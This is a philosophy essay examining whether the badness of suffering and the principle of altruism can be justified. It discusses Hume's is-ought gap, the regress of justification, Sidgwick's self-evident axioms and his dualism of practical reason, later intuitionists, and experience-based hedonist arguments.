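# Can Basic Moral Claims Be Justified? The Badness of Suffering and the Principle of Altruism

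## What the two claims say and why observation does not settle them

Much moral argument rests on two claims. The badness claim is that suffering is bad in itself, to some degree, whatever else is true of it. The principle of altruism is that another's good gives a person a reason to promote it. Most people accept both, and moral philosophers mostly use them as premises. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay on what people in rich countries owe to famine victims, Peter Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, housing or medicine are bad, and writes, "I shall not argue for this view." How someone could defend this view to a reader who objected is a question for metaethics, which studies whether moral claims can be true, what would make them true and how people could know them.

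### Three claims about one burn

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures first delivered in 1979, Thomas Nagel (2024) describes people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, since the neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own. Still, the question separates claims that people usually accept together.

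One claim is that the pain is bad for the neighbour, meaning that it makes his life worse. Another is that the pain is impersonally bad, meaning that it makes the world worse, from no one's point of view in particular. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, remarks that the two kinds of value usually go together but not always, as when an undeserving person receives a benefit that does not make the world better. Similarly, a believer in retribution may grant that a torturer's burn is bad for the torturer but deny that it makes the world worse. The remaining claim is that other people have a reason to relieve the burn, which is the principle of altruism applied to this case.

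Philosophers disagree about whether "bad for someone" and "bad, period" both make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) cites Richard Kraut, who holds that nothing can be good without being good for someone, and G. E. Moore, who struggled to make sense of "good for". In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma finds that attempts to show one notion incoherent or superfluous have not been decisive. So the badness claim has a personal and an impersonal reading, and an argument for the first may not establish the second.

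The words "in itself" and "to some degree" narrow the claim. A burn is bad as a means if it leads to infection or lost wages. It is bad in itself if it would still be bad without any such consequences. Moore's test for this kind of value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes, was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and judge it there. "To some degree" means that the badness counts against the experience but other considerations may outweigh it, as when cleaning a burn hurts but leaves the patient better off.

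Useful pain is therefore not a counterexample. Some philosophers do reject the claim, however. Andrew Lee, who accepts it, mentions in *Metaethical Experientialism* that LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield argue that nobody can assess the value of a pain apart from the context in which it occurs. This directly contradicts "whatever else is true of it". The badness claim is unconditional, but Swenson (2006), in *Pain and Value*, offers a weaker, conditional version that even a sceptic should accept: if anything is bad in itself, pain is.

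The principle of altruism has versions of different strengths. On the weakest, the man in the next bed has some reason to want his neighbour's pain relieved, but any trouble or expense might outweigh it. On a stronger version, the reason is weighty enough to compete with his own interests, though he may still be partial, giving extra weight to himself, his family or his group. The strongest version is universal benevolence, on which one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of any other. A parent who gives the last painkiller to their own child, who has a mild burn, instead of a stranger with a severe one violates universal benevolence but not the weaker versions.

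### How far the claims are independent

Universal benevolence gives no reason to treat a burn without an account of what is good or bad for people. Someone who believed that pain purifies the soul could, out of equal concern for everyone, leave every burn untreated. The claim that suffering is bad, in turn, leaves open who, if anyone, must act. Ethical egoists, who think that each person has reason to promote only their own good, can accept that suffering is bad for whoever suffers. Rachels (2002) points out in *Nagelian arguments against egoism* that, on the egoist view, the fact that a victim would suffer is by itself no reason for another person not to torture the victim. Rachels considers egoism wicked and very hard to refute.

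The impersonal reading is harder to separate from altruism. For Nagel, the impersonal badness of a pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not a mysterious further property of the pain. On that definition, the impersonal reading already contains a weak form of altruism. Lee stays neutral on whether a thing's badness entails that anyone has a reason to prevent it, which keeps the two claims separate.

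Nagel's definition depends almost entirely on the step from "awful for the one who has it" to "bad, period". Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel has not justified this step. Everyone's pain may be equally awful, but it does not follow that the awfulness is agent-neutral, meaning that it gives reasons to everyone and not only to the sufferer. The objection seems logically correct, and Nagel concedes that one can deny the impersonal badness of pain without contradiction, though he thinks it unreasonable to do so. Even if Nagel is right, a reason to want a neighbour's pain to stop falls well short of universal benevolence, because it leaves open how much that reason weighs against one's own concerns.

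Altruism also does not require impersonal badness. A person may think the burn is bad only for the patient and still think others should care about it for the patient's sake. As an alternative to Nagel's scheme, Korsgaard defends the view that values depend on the relations between persons and are neither subjective nor objective.

### What measurement leaves open

Doctors can measure how deep the burn goes, ask the patient to rate the pain, and watch whether the patient guards the limb or begs for drugs. From these findings they can answer many questions that matter morally, such as which of two patients is in more pain and whether a drug will help. Once people agree on which outcomes are bad, the findings also help determine whether the burn is bad as a means.

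Two observers could accept every finding and still disagree about whether the pain is bad in itself. It is hard to think of a test that would decide between them. A higher rating shows more intense pain, and more desperate avoidance shows a stronger wish to be rid of it, but the observer who denies that the pain is bad in itself can accept both results without having made a false prediction. Observation also leaves the principle of altruism unsettled. Psychologists could establish that most people feel distress at a stranger's burn and will pay something to relieve the stranger's pain. That would not settle whether people have a reason to relieve it, or whether they would still have one if they felt nothing.

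The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume identified the general difficulty, now known as the is-ought problem. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, his point was that no set of claims about plain matters of fact entails an evaluative claim. A valid argument for an evaluative conclusion has to include or presuppose an evaluative premise. The entry's own example is pain: whoever infers from someone's pain that something bad is happening is presupposing that pain is bad. Written out for the burn, the reasoning runs:

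1. The patient in the next bed is in pain.
2. Pain is bad.
3. So something bad is happening to the patient.
4. When something bad is happening to another, a bystander has a reason to stop it.
5. So a bystander has a reason to stop the patient's pain.

Observation can establish line 1. Line 2 is the badness claim and line 4 is a version of the principle of altruism, and this argument needs both to get from line 1 to the last line. An egoist can accept the first three lines without accepting line 4.

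Scholars dispute what Hume meant and whether he was right. Lee thinks that pain is an exception, and that facts about what it feels like do entail that it is bad. The problem also concerns only entailment, and observations do not entail most well-supported scientific theories either. Nagel argues that the whole body of appearances does not entail that values are real, but does not entail that there is a physical universe either. He says that anyone with a burn acutely wants to be rid of it and needs no training to want this, and he takes this as evidence, though not proof, of impersonal badness. Scholars also dispute whether ordinary evidence can support a claim about value without entailing it.

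### The regress of justification

If the badness claim does not follow from plain facts, it might follow from some other moral claim. People do answer this way when pressed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value, a speaker says that helping others in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that this is good because it brings them pleasure. Asked why pleasure is good, the speaker may have no answer except that it just is. The encyclopedia's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) presents a related problem about belief, using an argument that derives from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

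A belief is inferentially justified when it is justified at least partly by the believer's ability to infer it from other beliefs. If moral beliefs can be justified only in this way, each one needs premises. Purely factual premises are not enough because, as Hume argued, an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" alone. Premises about rationality or impartiality are normative without being moral, but the sceptic replies that they are not neutral, since rival theories of rationality lead to contrary moral conclusions. That leaves moral premises, which also need justification. The chain of reasons must therefore go on forever, circle back to where it began, or stop at a belief that is justified without inference.

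Infinitists accept the endless chain of reasons. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains, they forbid any reason that already contains the belief in question, and they hold that no reason is sufficiently justified without a further one. Hardly anyone defends an endless chain for moral beliefs. In the burn example, it is hard to see what even a fifth reason would be.

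A simple circular argument justifies nothing, because anyone who doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt the premise that repeats it. Coherentists argue, more subtly, that a moral belief is justified by fitting into a coherent body of beliefs. Sceptics answer that any belief, however ridiculous, fits into some consistent set. The egoist's outlook may be as coherent as the altruist's, so coherence alone seems unlikely to decide between them.

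The last possibility is a stopping point, or moral axiom, which is a moral claim that people accept without deriving it from other claims. Intuitionists think that some moral beliefs are self-evident or that people can directly perceive their truth. Reliabilists think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and contextualists think that a belief needs no argument if the setting does not call for one. The standard worry is that these views make moral beliefs too easy to justify. If two people know that they disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, it seems implausible that both are justified when neither has reasons to offer. This worry is weaker for the badness claim, which few people reject, than for universal benevolence, which anyone who defends partiality will contest.

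The sceptic rejects all three outcomes and concludes that nobody has justification for any moral belief. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But the same regress threatens beliefs on every other subject, so a sceptic who singles out morality has to show that moral stopping points are worse than the ones people rely on elsewhere.

### Justification, explanation and cause

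"Why is pain bad?" is an ambiguous question. The person asking may want a justification for believing that pain is bad, an explanation of what makes it bad, or a causal account of how people came to believe it. The example of aspirin shows that these are different. Patients had good grounds for believing that aspirin eased headaches long before anyone could explain how. An advertisement may have caused a particular patient to believe it, but the advertisement does not explain why the drug works.

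People who agree that pain is bad explain its badness in different ways. Swenson sorts these explanations into four families: pains are bad because people dislike them, because they are unpleasant, because they involve an urge to flee, or because they represent damage to the body. Someone who cannot choose among these may still be fully justified in believing that the burn is bad. Even saying that it "just is" bad leaves room for an explanation. According to the Stanford entry on intrinsic value, intrinsic goods do not derive their value from something else that has value, but they usually have it because of some non-evaluative feature. Similarly, the burn may be bad because it is unpleasant, without owing its badness to any other bad thing.

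Causal accounts of moral beliefs cause the most trouble, since "you only believe that because of your upbringing" sounds like a refutation. Nagel replies that a psychological account of a belief need not discredit it. A physicist's training helps explain why she sees a particle's track in a cloud chamber, but so does the particle's path. A causal account threatens a belief when the belief's truth plays no part in the account. Sharon Street and others argue that evolutionary accounts of moral beliefs are like this, and their conclusion depends on that premise, not just on the fact that moral beliefs have causes.

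### Realism and its rivals

Philosophers' answers also depend on what kind of claim they take "the burn is bad" to be. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes towards them, so the burn could be bad even in a society that approved of it. Anti-realism is the view that there are no such truths, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* warns that this definition is contentious. Some anti-realists think that moral statements express feelings or prescriptions; others, such as J. L. Mackie, think that they express false beliefs. Still others think that there are moral truths but that they depend on attitudes.

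Naturalism is the view that moral facts are natural facts, which experience and science can study. The badness of the burn might consist in its unpleasantness. Naturalists have no special difficulty saying what would count as evidence for a moral claim, but calling the burn bad seems to add something to any description of its natural features. Non-naturalists believe that there are moral facts but that they are not natural ones. They can accommodate the impression that "bad" adds something, but they have to explain how moral facts fit in with the natural world and how anyone learns about them.

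Taking a side here does not provide a justification. A realist can believe that the burn is bad whatever anyone thinks of it and still doubt that anyone can know this.

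## The view that the claims are self-evident

Intuitionists think that the regress of justification can stop at a moral claim, because understanding some moral claims is enough to justify believing them. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher and utilitarian, made the most careful case for this view, and much of it consists of rejecting claims that might seem self-evident. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he writes that "I ought to speak the truth" and "I ought to keep my promises" may well be true but are not self-evident to him. He thinks that a few principles that are more abstract are as self-evident as a mathematical axiom.

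### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick sets four conditions for a claim that seems self-evident: its terms must be clear and precise, careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident, it must be consistent with the other claims that people accept on the same basis, and other competent judges must not deny it.

Read literally, the reflection test would make the other three tests unnecessary, since any claim that passed it would already be self-evident. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, instead takes it to require people to check whether a claim strikes them as true because they understand it, or whether their conviction comes from a feeling or a habit. Sidgwick's example of habit is etiquette. People often see what is polite as immediately and clearly as they see what is right, but a little thought shows them that custom ultimately determines what is polite.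 Feelings can mislead too, because people tend to call desirable whatever they desire.

The agreement test rests on the idea that truth is the same for everyone. If two people contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken. Either person who has no more reason to suspect the other's judgement than their own must become neutral on the question, at least for a time.

Everyday moral rules tend to pass some of these tests only by failing others. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but only while the rule is left vague. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a promise still binds if circumstances have changed completely and the person who received it has died. A rule precise enough to cover such cases needs so many qualifications that it no longer looks self-evident, and people no longer agree on it.

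### The axioms and the two steps to benevolence

According to Sidgwick's axiom of justice, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, the mere fact that they are different people cannot make it right for A to treat B that way. A burn patient who would complain if others ignored his groans must therefore point to some relevant difference between them before he ignores his neighbour's. Sidgwick admits that the axiom only shifts the burden of proof. An egoist can satisfy it by accepting that everyone may ignore everyone else.

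The axiom of prudence is that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. Next week's pain may count for less than today's because it is less certain, but not because it is later.

Sidgwick builds the axiom of benevolence on the same model. A person's good on the whole is made up of the goods of different moments, and universal good is made up of the goods of different individuals. He then takes two steps:

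1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, and not merely at a particular part of it.

From these he deduces the principle of universal benevolence, that each person is morally bound to give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, except where the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or bring about. On this principle, if one dose of painkiller is left and the neighbour's burn is worse, the patient should give up the dose.

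An egoist can accept the first step of Sidgwick's argument and reject the second. Broad's *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* describes an egoist who admits that other people's good experiences are just as good as his own, but who holds that each person has a duty to produce them only in himself. This view is consistent, so the argument refutes egoism only if the second step is self-evident.

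Davies (2015) points out a different problem with the first step. Everyone's good would also be equally important from the point of view of the universe if nobody's good mattered at all. In that case, aiming at good generally would give nobody a reason to treat a burn. To rule this out, Sidgwick needs the further premise that what is good or bad for individuals also matters impersonally. Applied to pain, that premise is the impersonal reading of the badness claim.

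The badness claim is not one of Sidgwick's axioms. They are about how to distribute concern among people and times, and they leave open what is good or bad. Sidgwick believes that happiness is the ultimate good, but he thinks establishing this takes "a more indirect mode of reasoning". A reader could therefore accept all three axioms and still have no justification for believing that suffering is bad.

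G. E. Moore makes the missing claim in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he writes that he cannot avoid thinking that the consciousness of intense pain may be a great evil by itself. Pleasure, by contrast, he thinks has at most slight value on its own. He also thinks that adding pain to an evil state of mind can make the whole better, for instance when a cruel person suffers, but that the pain itself is still bad. On this view, a believer in retribution can accept the badness claim.

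### Applying the tests

The badness claim is fairly clear once a speaker has said whether they mean bad for the sufferer or bad impersonally. "Suffering" is still vague, since it is unclear whether a bad itch counts. Sidgwick thought that a genuine intuition should reveal the limits of its own principle. Hurka considers this a serious challenge, but doubts that it applies only to the views Sidgwick was attacking. Consistency is easier to establish, because the claim that suffering is bad to some degree does not conflict with the claim that a surgeon should sometimes cause it.

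The test of reflection is harder for the claim to pass. Anyone with a burn desperately wants the pain to stop, and Sidgwick warned people not to mistake such strong feelings for intuitions. An intuitionist can answer that the claim still seems true of pains in which the thinker has no stake, such as those of a stranger who died centuries ago. That answer helps, although sympathy could be producing the conviction in such cases. The claim does well on the test of agreement, though a few philosophers hold that a pain has no value apart from its context.

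The weak principle of altruism, that a neighbour's pain gives a person some reason to relieve it, does about as well, and the main dissenters are egoists. Universal benevolence does much worse. It is unclear whether the principle requires the greatest total good or the greatest average, which can differ when an act changes the size of the population. Sidgwick also admits that it demands more than the duty of benevolence that common sense recognises. He accounts for this gap by arguing that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them, so ordinary partiality may be a sensible way of pursuing universal good. He also predicts that a "plain man", asked whether it would be morally right to seek his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, would unhesitatingly answer no.

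Hurka finds this prediction highly dubious and notes that Sidgwick had no survey to support it. The axiom would also permit killing one innocent person whenever this produced slightly greater benefits for others, and it is not credible that ordinary people would accept that without hesitation. Sidgwick cites two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant, as evidence of expert agreement. But Kant accepted benevolence only as one duty among others and did not think it permitted lying or killing.

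Hurka argues that Sidgwick's axioms have two forms. In the weaker form, people ought to promote the good of others when other things are equal. This seems evident and most people accept it, but it does not yield utilitarianism. The stronger form does yield utilitarianism, but it requires people to promote the greatest good whatever other considerations apply, and many people reject this after reflection. Sidgwick himself had raised the same objection to the duty to keep promises.

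Some interpreters defend Sidgwick by reading him as asserting only the weak form and adding that no rival principle is self-evident. Benevolence would then prevail because it has no self-evident rival. This is a better argument, but it rests on a negative claim that Sidgwick takes eleven chapters to defend, so its conclusion is not self-evident. He also could not then call egoism self-evident, as he wanted to.

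### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick's own system had trouble with the consistency test because he found egoism about as hard to give up as benevolence. He writes that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should not affect a person's ultimate aims.

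Suppose that the patient with the last dose will suffer badly without it, but his neighbour will suffer more. Benevolence requires him to hand it over, but prudence makes it irrational for him to sacrifice his own happiness. Sidgwick held that both requirements seem to come from reason, and this conflict is the dualism of practical reason. Appealing to self-evidence was supposed to yield certainty, but in this case it supports two incompatible answers.

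If God rewarded the generous patient in an afterlife, the answers would agree again, since handing over the dose would also be in the patient's interest. But Sidgwick had no intuition that such a God exists, only a wish that duty be rewarded. Without a guaranteed reward, he thought, what seems reasonable is fundamentally contradictory, and the apparent intuitions behind it may be illusory. People would still have sympathy and habit to guide them, and duty and self-interest would ordinarily coincide. Where they conflicted, people would have to decide by non-rational impulse. In a bleaker passage from the first edition, quoted in *Essays on Henry Sidgwick* (1992), he wrote that the "Cosmos of Duty" is reduced to a "Chaos".

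Moore thought that Sidgwick had misunderstood the problem. He argues in his chapter on hedonism that if two principles contradict each other, no change in the facts can remove the contradiction, and even an omnipotent God could only ensure that they recommend the same acts. This seems right. Moore also argued that egoism contradicts itself, because it makes each person's happiness the only good. But Broad's egoist doesn't claim this. He claims only that his own happiness is the only good he has a duty to pursue. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have since tried to resolve the conflict between egoism and benevolence by arguing that evolution explains away the appeal of egoism but not that of benevolence.

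In their weaker forms the two principles do not contradict each other, because the patient can have both a reason to keep the dose and a reason to give it away. They still do not settle what he should do.

### Ross, Audi and Huemer

W. D. Ross built a theory out of such weaker principles. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross 1930) lists several "prima facie duties", features of an act that count towards its being a duty but that other features can outweigh. They include keeping promises, improving the condition of others and the more stringent duty of not injuring them. If someone breaks a trivial appointment to help accident victims, the promise still counts for something, but relieving distress counts for more.

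Ross holds that the general principles are self-evident but that judgements about particular acts are not. No rule determines how much weight each duty has, so the decision about the painkiller can only be a considered opinion. Ross therefore supports a weak principle of altruism and rejects universal benevolence. He writes that it makes "a vast difference" whether the person who gains is oneself, a benefactor or a stranger.

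Ross also denied that self-evident principles are evident from birth or at first sight. People notice that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same holds for balls on a wire, and eventually see that it must hold for any two pairs. Similarly, they recognise the rightness of particular acts of kindness or promise-keeping before they grasp the general principles behind them.

Robert Audi, the most influential recent defender of self-evidence, distinguishes it from obviousness. On his definition, quoted in Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a self-evident proposition is a truth that one is justified in believing if one adequately understands it, and that one knows if one believes it on the basis of that understanding. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which many people doubt until they think of surrogacy. Stratton-Lake explains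 in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* that on earlier accounts understanding compelled belief, whereas on Audi's it only justifies belief. So a person can understand a self-evident claim and not believe it. There may also be good arguments for a self-evident claim, although nobody needs them to be justified in believing it.

Not every obvious moral claim is self-evident. Bedke borrows Sarah McGrath's example that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone could fully understand this claim without being justified in believing it, presumably because they did not know what smoking does to people. The badness claim does not seem to need extra information, at least for anyone who knows what suffering is like. But it is not clear how understanding a claim could provide evidence for it. Audi has suggested that adequately understanding a claim includes directly apprehending what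 makes it true. This may be correct, but it comes close to restating what intuitionists need to explain.

According to Bedke, most recent intuitionists avoid relying on self-evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics* reports that Michael Huemer, for example, rejects talk of self-evident moral propositions but treats intuitions as basic evidence. His principle is that if something seems true to a person, they have at least some justification for believing it unless something defeats that justification. A defeater may be evidence that the claim is false, or a reason to distrust the way things seem. A stick in water looks bent, which is a reason to believe it is bent until one learns about refraction. It still looks bent to someone who no longer believes it is, so a seeming is not the same as a belief. Huemer defends the principle partly by arguing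 that its critics rely on it, since they reject it only because their objections seem true to them.

On this principle, a person to whom the neighbour's burn seems bad has some justification for the badness claim, even if the claim has not yet passed Sidgwick's tests. This justification is weaker than the certainty Sidgwick wanted, but easier to get. A parent to whom their own child's mild burn seems to matter more than a stranger's severe one has some justification for that belief too. So does a bigot to whom the suffering of foreigners seems unimportant, until a defeater turns up. Huemer's principle therefore initially supports both claims but gives universal benevolence no advantage over partiality, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on defeaters.

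### Moral claims as conceptual truths

Understanding is enough in the case of the grandmother because the claim follows from what "grandmother" and "grandchild" mean. If basic moral claims were also true because of the concepts they contain, the puzzle about understanding would mostly disappear. Moore ruled this out in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, where he insists that claims about what is good are synthetic, meaning not true by definition. Sidgwick had also warned against "sham-axioms", which look self-evident only because they are close to tautologies.

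Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that some substantive moral claims, which they call moral fixed points, are conceptual truths. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong, other things equal, to kill people for fun, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. On their view, these claims are true because of the nature of concepts such as wrongness. Someone who sincerely saw nothing wrong with killing people for fun would have failed to grasp what moral wrongness is, rather than having an unusual moral outlook.

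The second example is a weak principle of altruism, so the proposal would be useful if it worked. It would not establish universal benevolence, because someone can deny that principle without being confused about concepts. It would also not directly establish that suffering is bad, because the fixed points concern wrongness and reasons, not the value of experiences.

Critics reply that people can intelligibly deny the fixed points. "Some bachelors are married" is baffling, but Mackie and others have defended the view that nothing is morally wrong, not even killing for fun, and they seem to understand the word "wrong" as well as their opponents do. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can answer that competent speakers sometimes deny conceptual truths, especially when a theory leads them to. For example, some people deny that a grandmother could bear her own grandchild. But they give way once someone describes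 a surrogate pregnancy, and no comparable explanation has had this effect on sceptics about morality. An egoist could also concede that the concept of a moral reason includes a reason to help, and then ask why he should care about moral reasons, which would restate the disagreement about altruism without resolving it.

### Does "self-evident" only mean "certain to me"?

In a dialogue P. F. Strawson published in 1949, one speaker insists that everybody knows cruelty is bad, and the other suggests that the trouble with moral facts is how we know and learn them. Scarfone (2018) begins *The Trouble About Moral Facts* with this exchange and concludes that even if there are moral truths, nobody knows them. Someone who calls a claim self-evident seems able to answer "How do you know?" only with "I see that it is true", which a merely stubborn person would also say.

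Moore had already tried to separate self-evidence from feeling sure. He says that a self-evident proposition is true, and that no other proposition is the reason for its truth. Its being evident to someone, or even to all mankind, does not make it true, though it is a reason for those people to believe it. But Moore's distinction does not help anyone tell when their sureness is a good guide, and in practice he reported what was evident to him.

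Sidgwick's tests help more, because a claim can fail them even when people are confident of it. Most people are very confident about promises and manners, yet he denied that either subject has axioms of its own, so his tests do more than label confidence. But a thinker who applies them relies on further judgements about how things seem on reflection. A person can check a stick that looks bent by running a finger along it. Ethics has no similar outside check, except perhaps the agreement of other people who have reflected separately, and they may share the same biases. Intuitionists often reply that people cannot check memory or reasoning without relying on memory or reasoning. That reply shows that the lack of an outside check does not by itself discredit a source of belief, but it does not show that moral reflection is reliable.

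### Opponents with the contrary intuition

Sidgwick and Ross were both careful thinkers, and both compared moral axioms with mathematical ones. But Sidgwick did not find the duty to keep promises self-evident, while Ross found it "as self-evident as anything could be" that a promise creates a moral claim. Part of this dispute is only apparent, because Sidgwick was looking for a rule that determines what to do, and Ross meant that a promise is one consideration among several.

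On benevolence, Broad thinks that common sense holds a view he calls self-referential altruism, according to which everyone has some obligation to help anyone, but its urgency depends on how the other person is related to the agent. On this view, people should give up a good deal of their own well-being for a moderate gain to their parents, children or benefactors, but need not give up much for even a substantial gain to strangers. On Broad's account, common sense finds impartial benevolence immorally selfish in some respects and "immorally universalistic" in others. It also treats the special obligations as resting directly on the relationships. Sidgwick's explanation, that partiality is an efficient way of promoting universal good, therefore misdescribes what people think, although they could be wrong about their own reasons.

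Ross advises readers who do not share his convictions to reflect again, in the hope that they will come to agree. Intuitionists can sometimes do better. Sidgwick argues in *The establishment of ethical first principles* that even when a principle needs no proof, a particular person may need reasoning that connects it with what they already believe. An egoist who says that his happiness is good as part of universal good has to explain why other people's happiness is not part of it too. But Sidgwick acknowledged that this argument does not work against an egoist who says only that he has reason to pursue his own happiness.

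On Audi's account, intuitionists can also reply that some dissenters may not adequately understand the claim they reject. This is sometimes plausible, since many people who deny that pain is bad in itself turn out to mean that useful or deserved pain is not bad overall, which is compatible with the badness claim. As a general answer to disagreement, the reply is much too convenient, because dissenters can say the same about intuitionists. It is especially weak as a defence of universal benevolence, because Ross and Broad plainly understood that principle and rejected it. Unless intuitionists can find some independent fault in intuitions that favour partiality, Sidgwick's rule about disagreement requires them to be neutral about universal benevolence. The badness claim also has some informed opponents, though fewer, and once intuitionists have cleared up the misunderstandings, they can only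 ask these opponents to think about the burn again.

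## The view that suffering reveals its own badness

Intuitionists can only ask a doubter to think about the burn again. Some philosophers think this is good advice, because attending to a burn supplies evidence that reflecting on the words "pain" and "bad" does not. They think people know that suffering is bad because they know what it is like. The regress of justification would then stop at an experience that nearly everyone has had. Defenders of this view disagree about whether people feel the badness itself or whether it follows from what they feel, and about whether only experiences can be good or bad.

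### Badness as a felt quality

Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, gives the most direct version of this view. Hewitt, who now publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, holds that badness is a quality of experience, like the redness a person experiences on seeing a tomato. A burn, a fright and a week of despair differ in most respects, but she thinks they share a single negative feeling, which is badness itself. On her view, the badness of a burn is in how it feels, and the feeling is not a sign of badness located elsewhere, such as in the damaged skin.

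On her account, people also get their concept of badness from this feeling, so it is a conceptual truth that an experience with this quality is bad. Its badness does not depend on what anyone thinks about it, just as judging a red experience to be blue does not make it blue. Her view is therefore a form of moral realism. It is also a form of naturalism, because feelings are part of the natural world, and of hedonism, because she thinks only experiences are good or bad in themselves.

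An opponent may doubt that there is any such quality and suggest that a pain is a neutral sensation together with a disposition to avoid it. Hewitt replies with cases in which either the feeling or the avoidance occurs without the other. In an imagined case, a woman smiles and asks for more whenever someone pricks her with a pin, while inwardly she desperately wants it to stop. In a real case, the researcher C. W. Sem-Jacobsen electrically stimulated a patient's brain at a site he took to produce pleasure. She smiled and laughed, but one day she became angry and told him that she did not enjoy the stimulations at all. Newborn babies cannot plan an escape, yet most people believe that they can feel pain. Conversely, people with severed spinal cords may pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus without reporting any pain.

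These cases make it likely that pain involves more than outward avoidance, although Sem-Jacobsen's patient is only one person, and she may have changed her mind about the stimulations. They are weaker evidence about what else pain involves. An opponent can agree that aversion has a distinctive feel but deny that this feel is badness, and Hewitt acknowledges that this is a further question. She suggests that people could still pick out bananas if red and yellow traded places in their experience, but would probably not go on behaving as before if dangerous things felt good and useful things felt bad. This suggests that the character of a feeling affects behavior. But a feeling could be very well suited to making people avoid hot stoves without being bad in the sense that the badness claim requires.

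Moore's "open question" argument is aimed at definitions like Hewitt's. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", nobody could sensibly ask whether something pleasant was good, yet people do ask. Hewitt answers that they are usually asking whether a pleasure is good all things considered, which depends on its consequences. This plausibly explains doubts about a drunken evening, but it doesn't explain nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad. They deny that a burn is bad even when consequences are set aside. On Hewitt's account they would be contradicting themselves, but their claim seems intelligible, even if it is false.

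### What survives moral disagreement

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from reasons to distrust moral beliefs in general. In outline:

1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about basic moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, people should keep only beliefs that come from reliable processes.
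4. The usual sources of moral belief are unreliable.
5. So people should give up the moral beliefs that come from those sources.

Sinhababu's main illustration of moral disagreement comes from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women who had slept with them, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu doubts that different factual beliefs can explain most such disagreements, because the moral attitude often comes first. For example, people who already think that men should rule over women will easily believe that women are less rational.

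The argument for the fourth premise is that if many moral beliefs are false, a process that produced most moral beliefs must have produced many false ones. He thinks this discredits ordinary intuition. It also discredits reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, because it starts from the judgements in doubt. Conceptual analysis is reliable, but it shows only how moral concepts relate to one another, not that anything is good or bad.

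Sinhababu makes one exception for introspection of what an experience is like. Someone who looks at a lemon can tell, by attending to the experience, that the experience is bright. He thinks people can tell in the same way that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Introspection is not infallible, but he notes that even Eric Schwitzgebel, one of its leading critics, grants that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu compares using introspection to learn about value with Galileo's use of the telescope to observe Jupiter after it had proved reliable for distant objects on Earth. He concludes that people should believe that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad, along with whatever follows from this, and should doubt all other moral claims but not deny them.

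The telescope was a good guide to Jupiter because telescopes can detect moons. Similarly, introspection's good record on brightness supports trusting it about other features of experience, but that includes badness only if badness is such a feature. Someone who denies that it is will say that the patient knows by introspection that he is in pain and judges by intuition that pain is bad. If that is correct, the badness claim comes from a source that Sinhababu has already rejected. He also cannot defend the claim by pointing out that nearly everyone accepts it, because he argues that unreliable processes can produce agreement too. For example, parents' control over their children's upbringing would explain a general belief that people should look after their elderly parents.

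Sinhababu's treatment of dissenters raises a similar problem. Someone who feels guilty about sex may believe that sexual pleasure is bad, and he plausibly attributes this belief to guilt rather than introspection. But he also thinks that unpleasant feelings in general lead people to judge things bad, and that this process is unreliable. Pain is very unpleasant, so a critic can explain the belief that pain is bad in the same way. To answer the critic, Sinhababu needs a way to tell which process produced the belief. He can't rely on the strength of the conviction, since the person who feels guilty is also convinced.

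### From what pain is like to its badness

Lee defends a more modest thesis, that some facts about what experiences are like entail facts about their value. One good example would prove it. He does not identify badness with a feeling, and he leaves open whether friendship or knowledge might be good in themselves.

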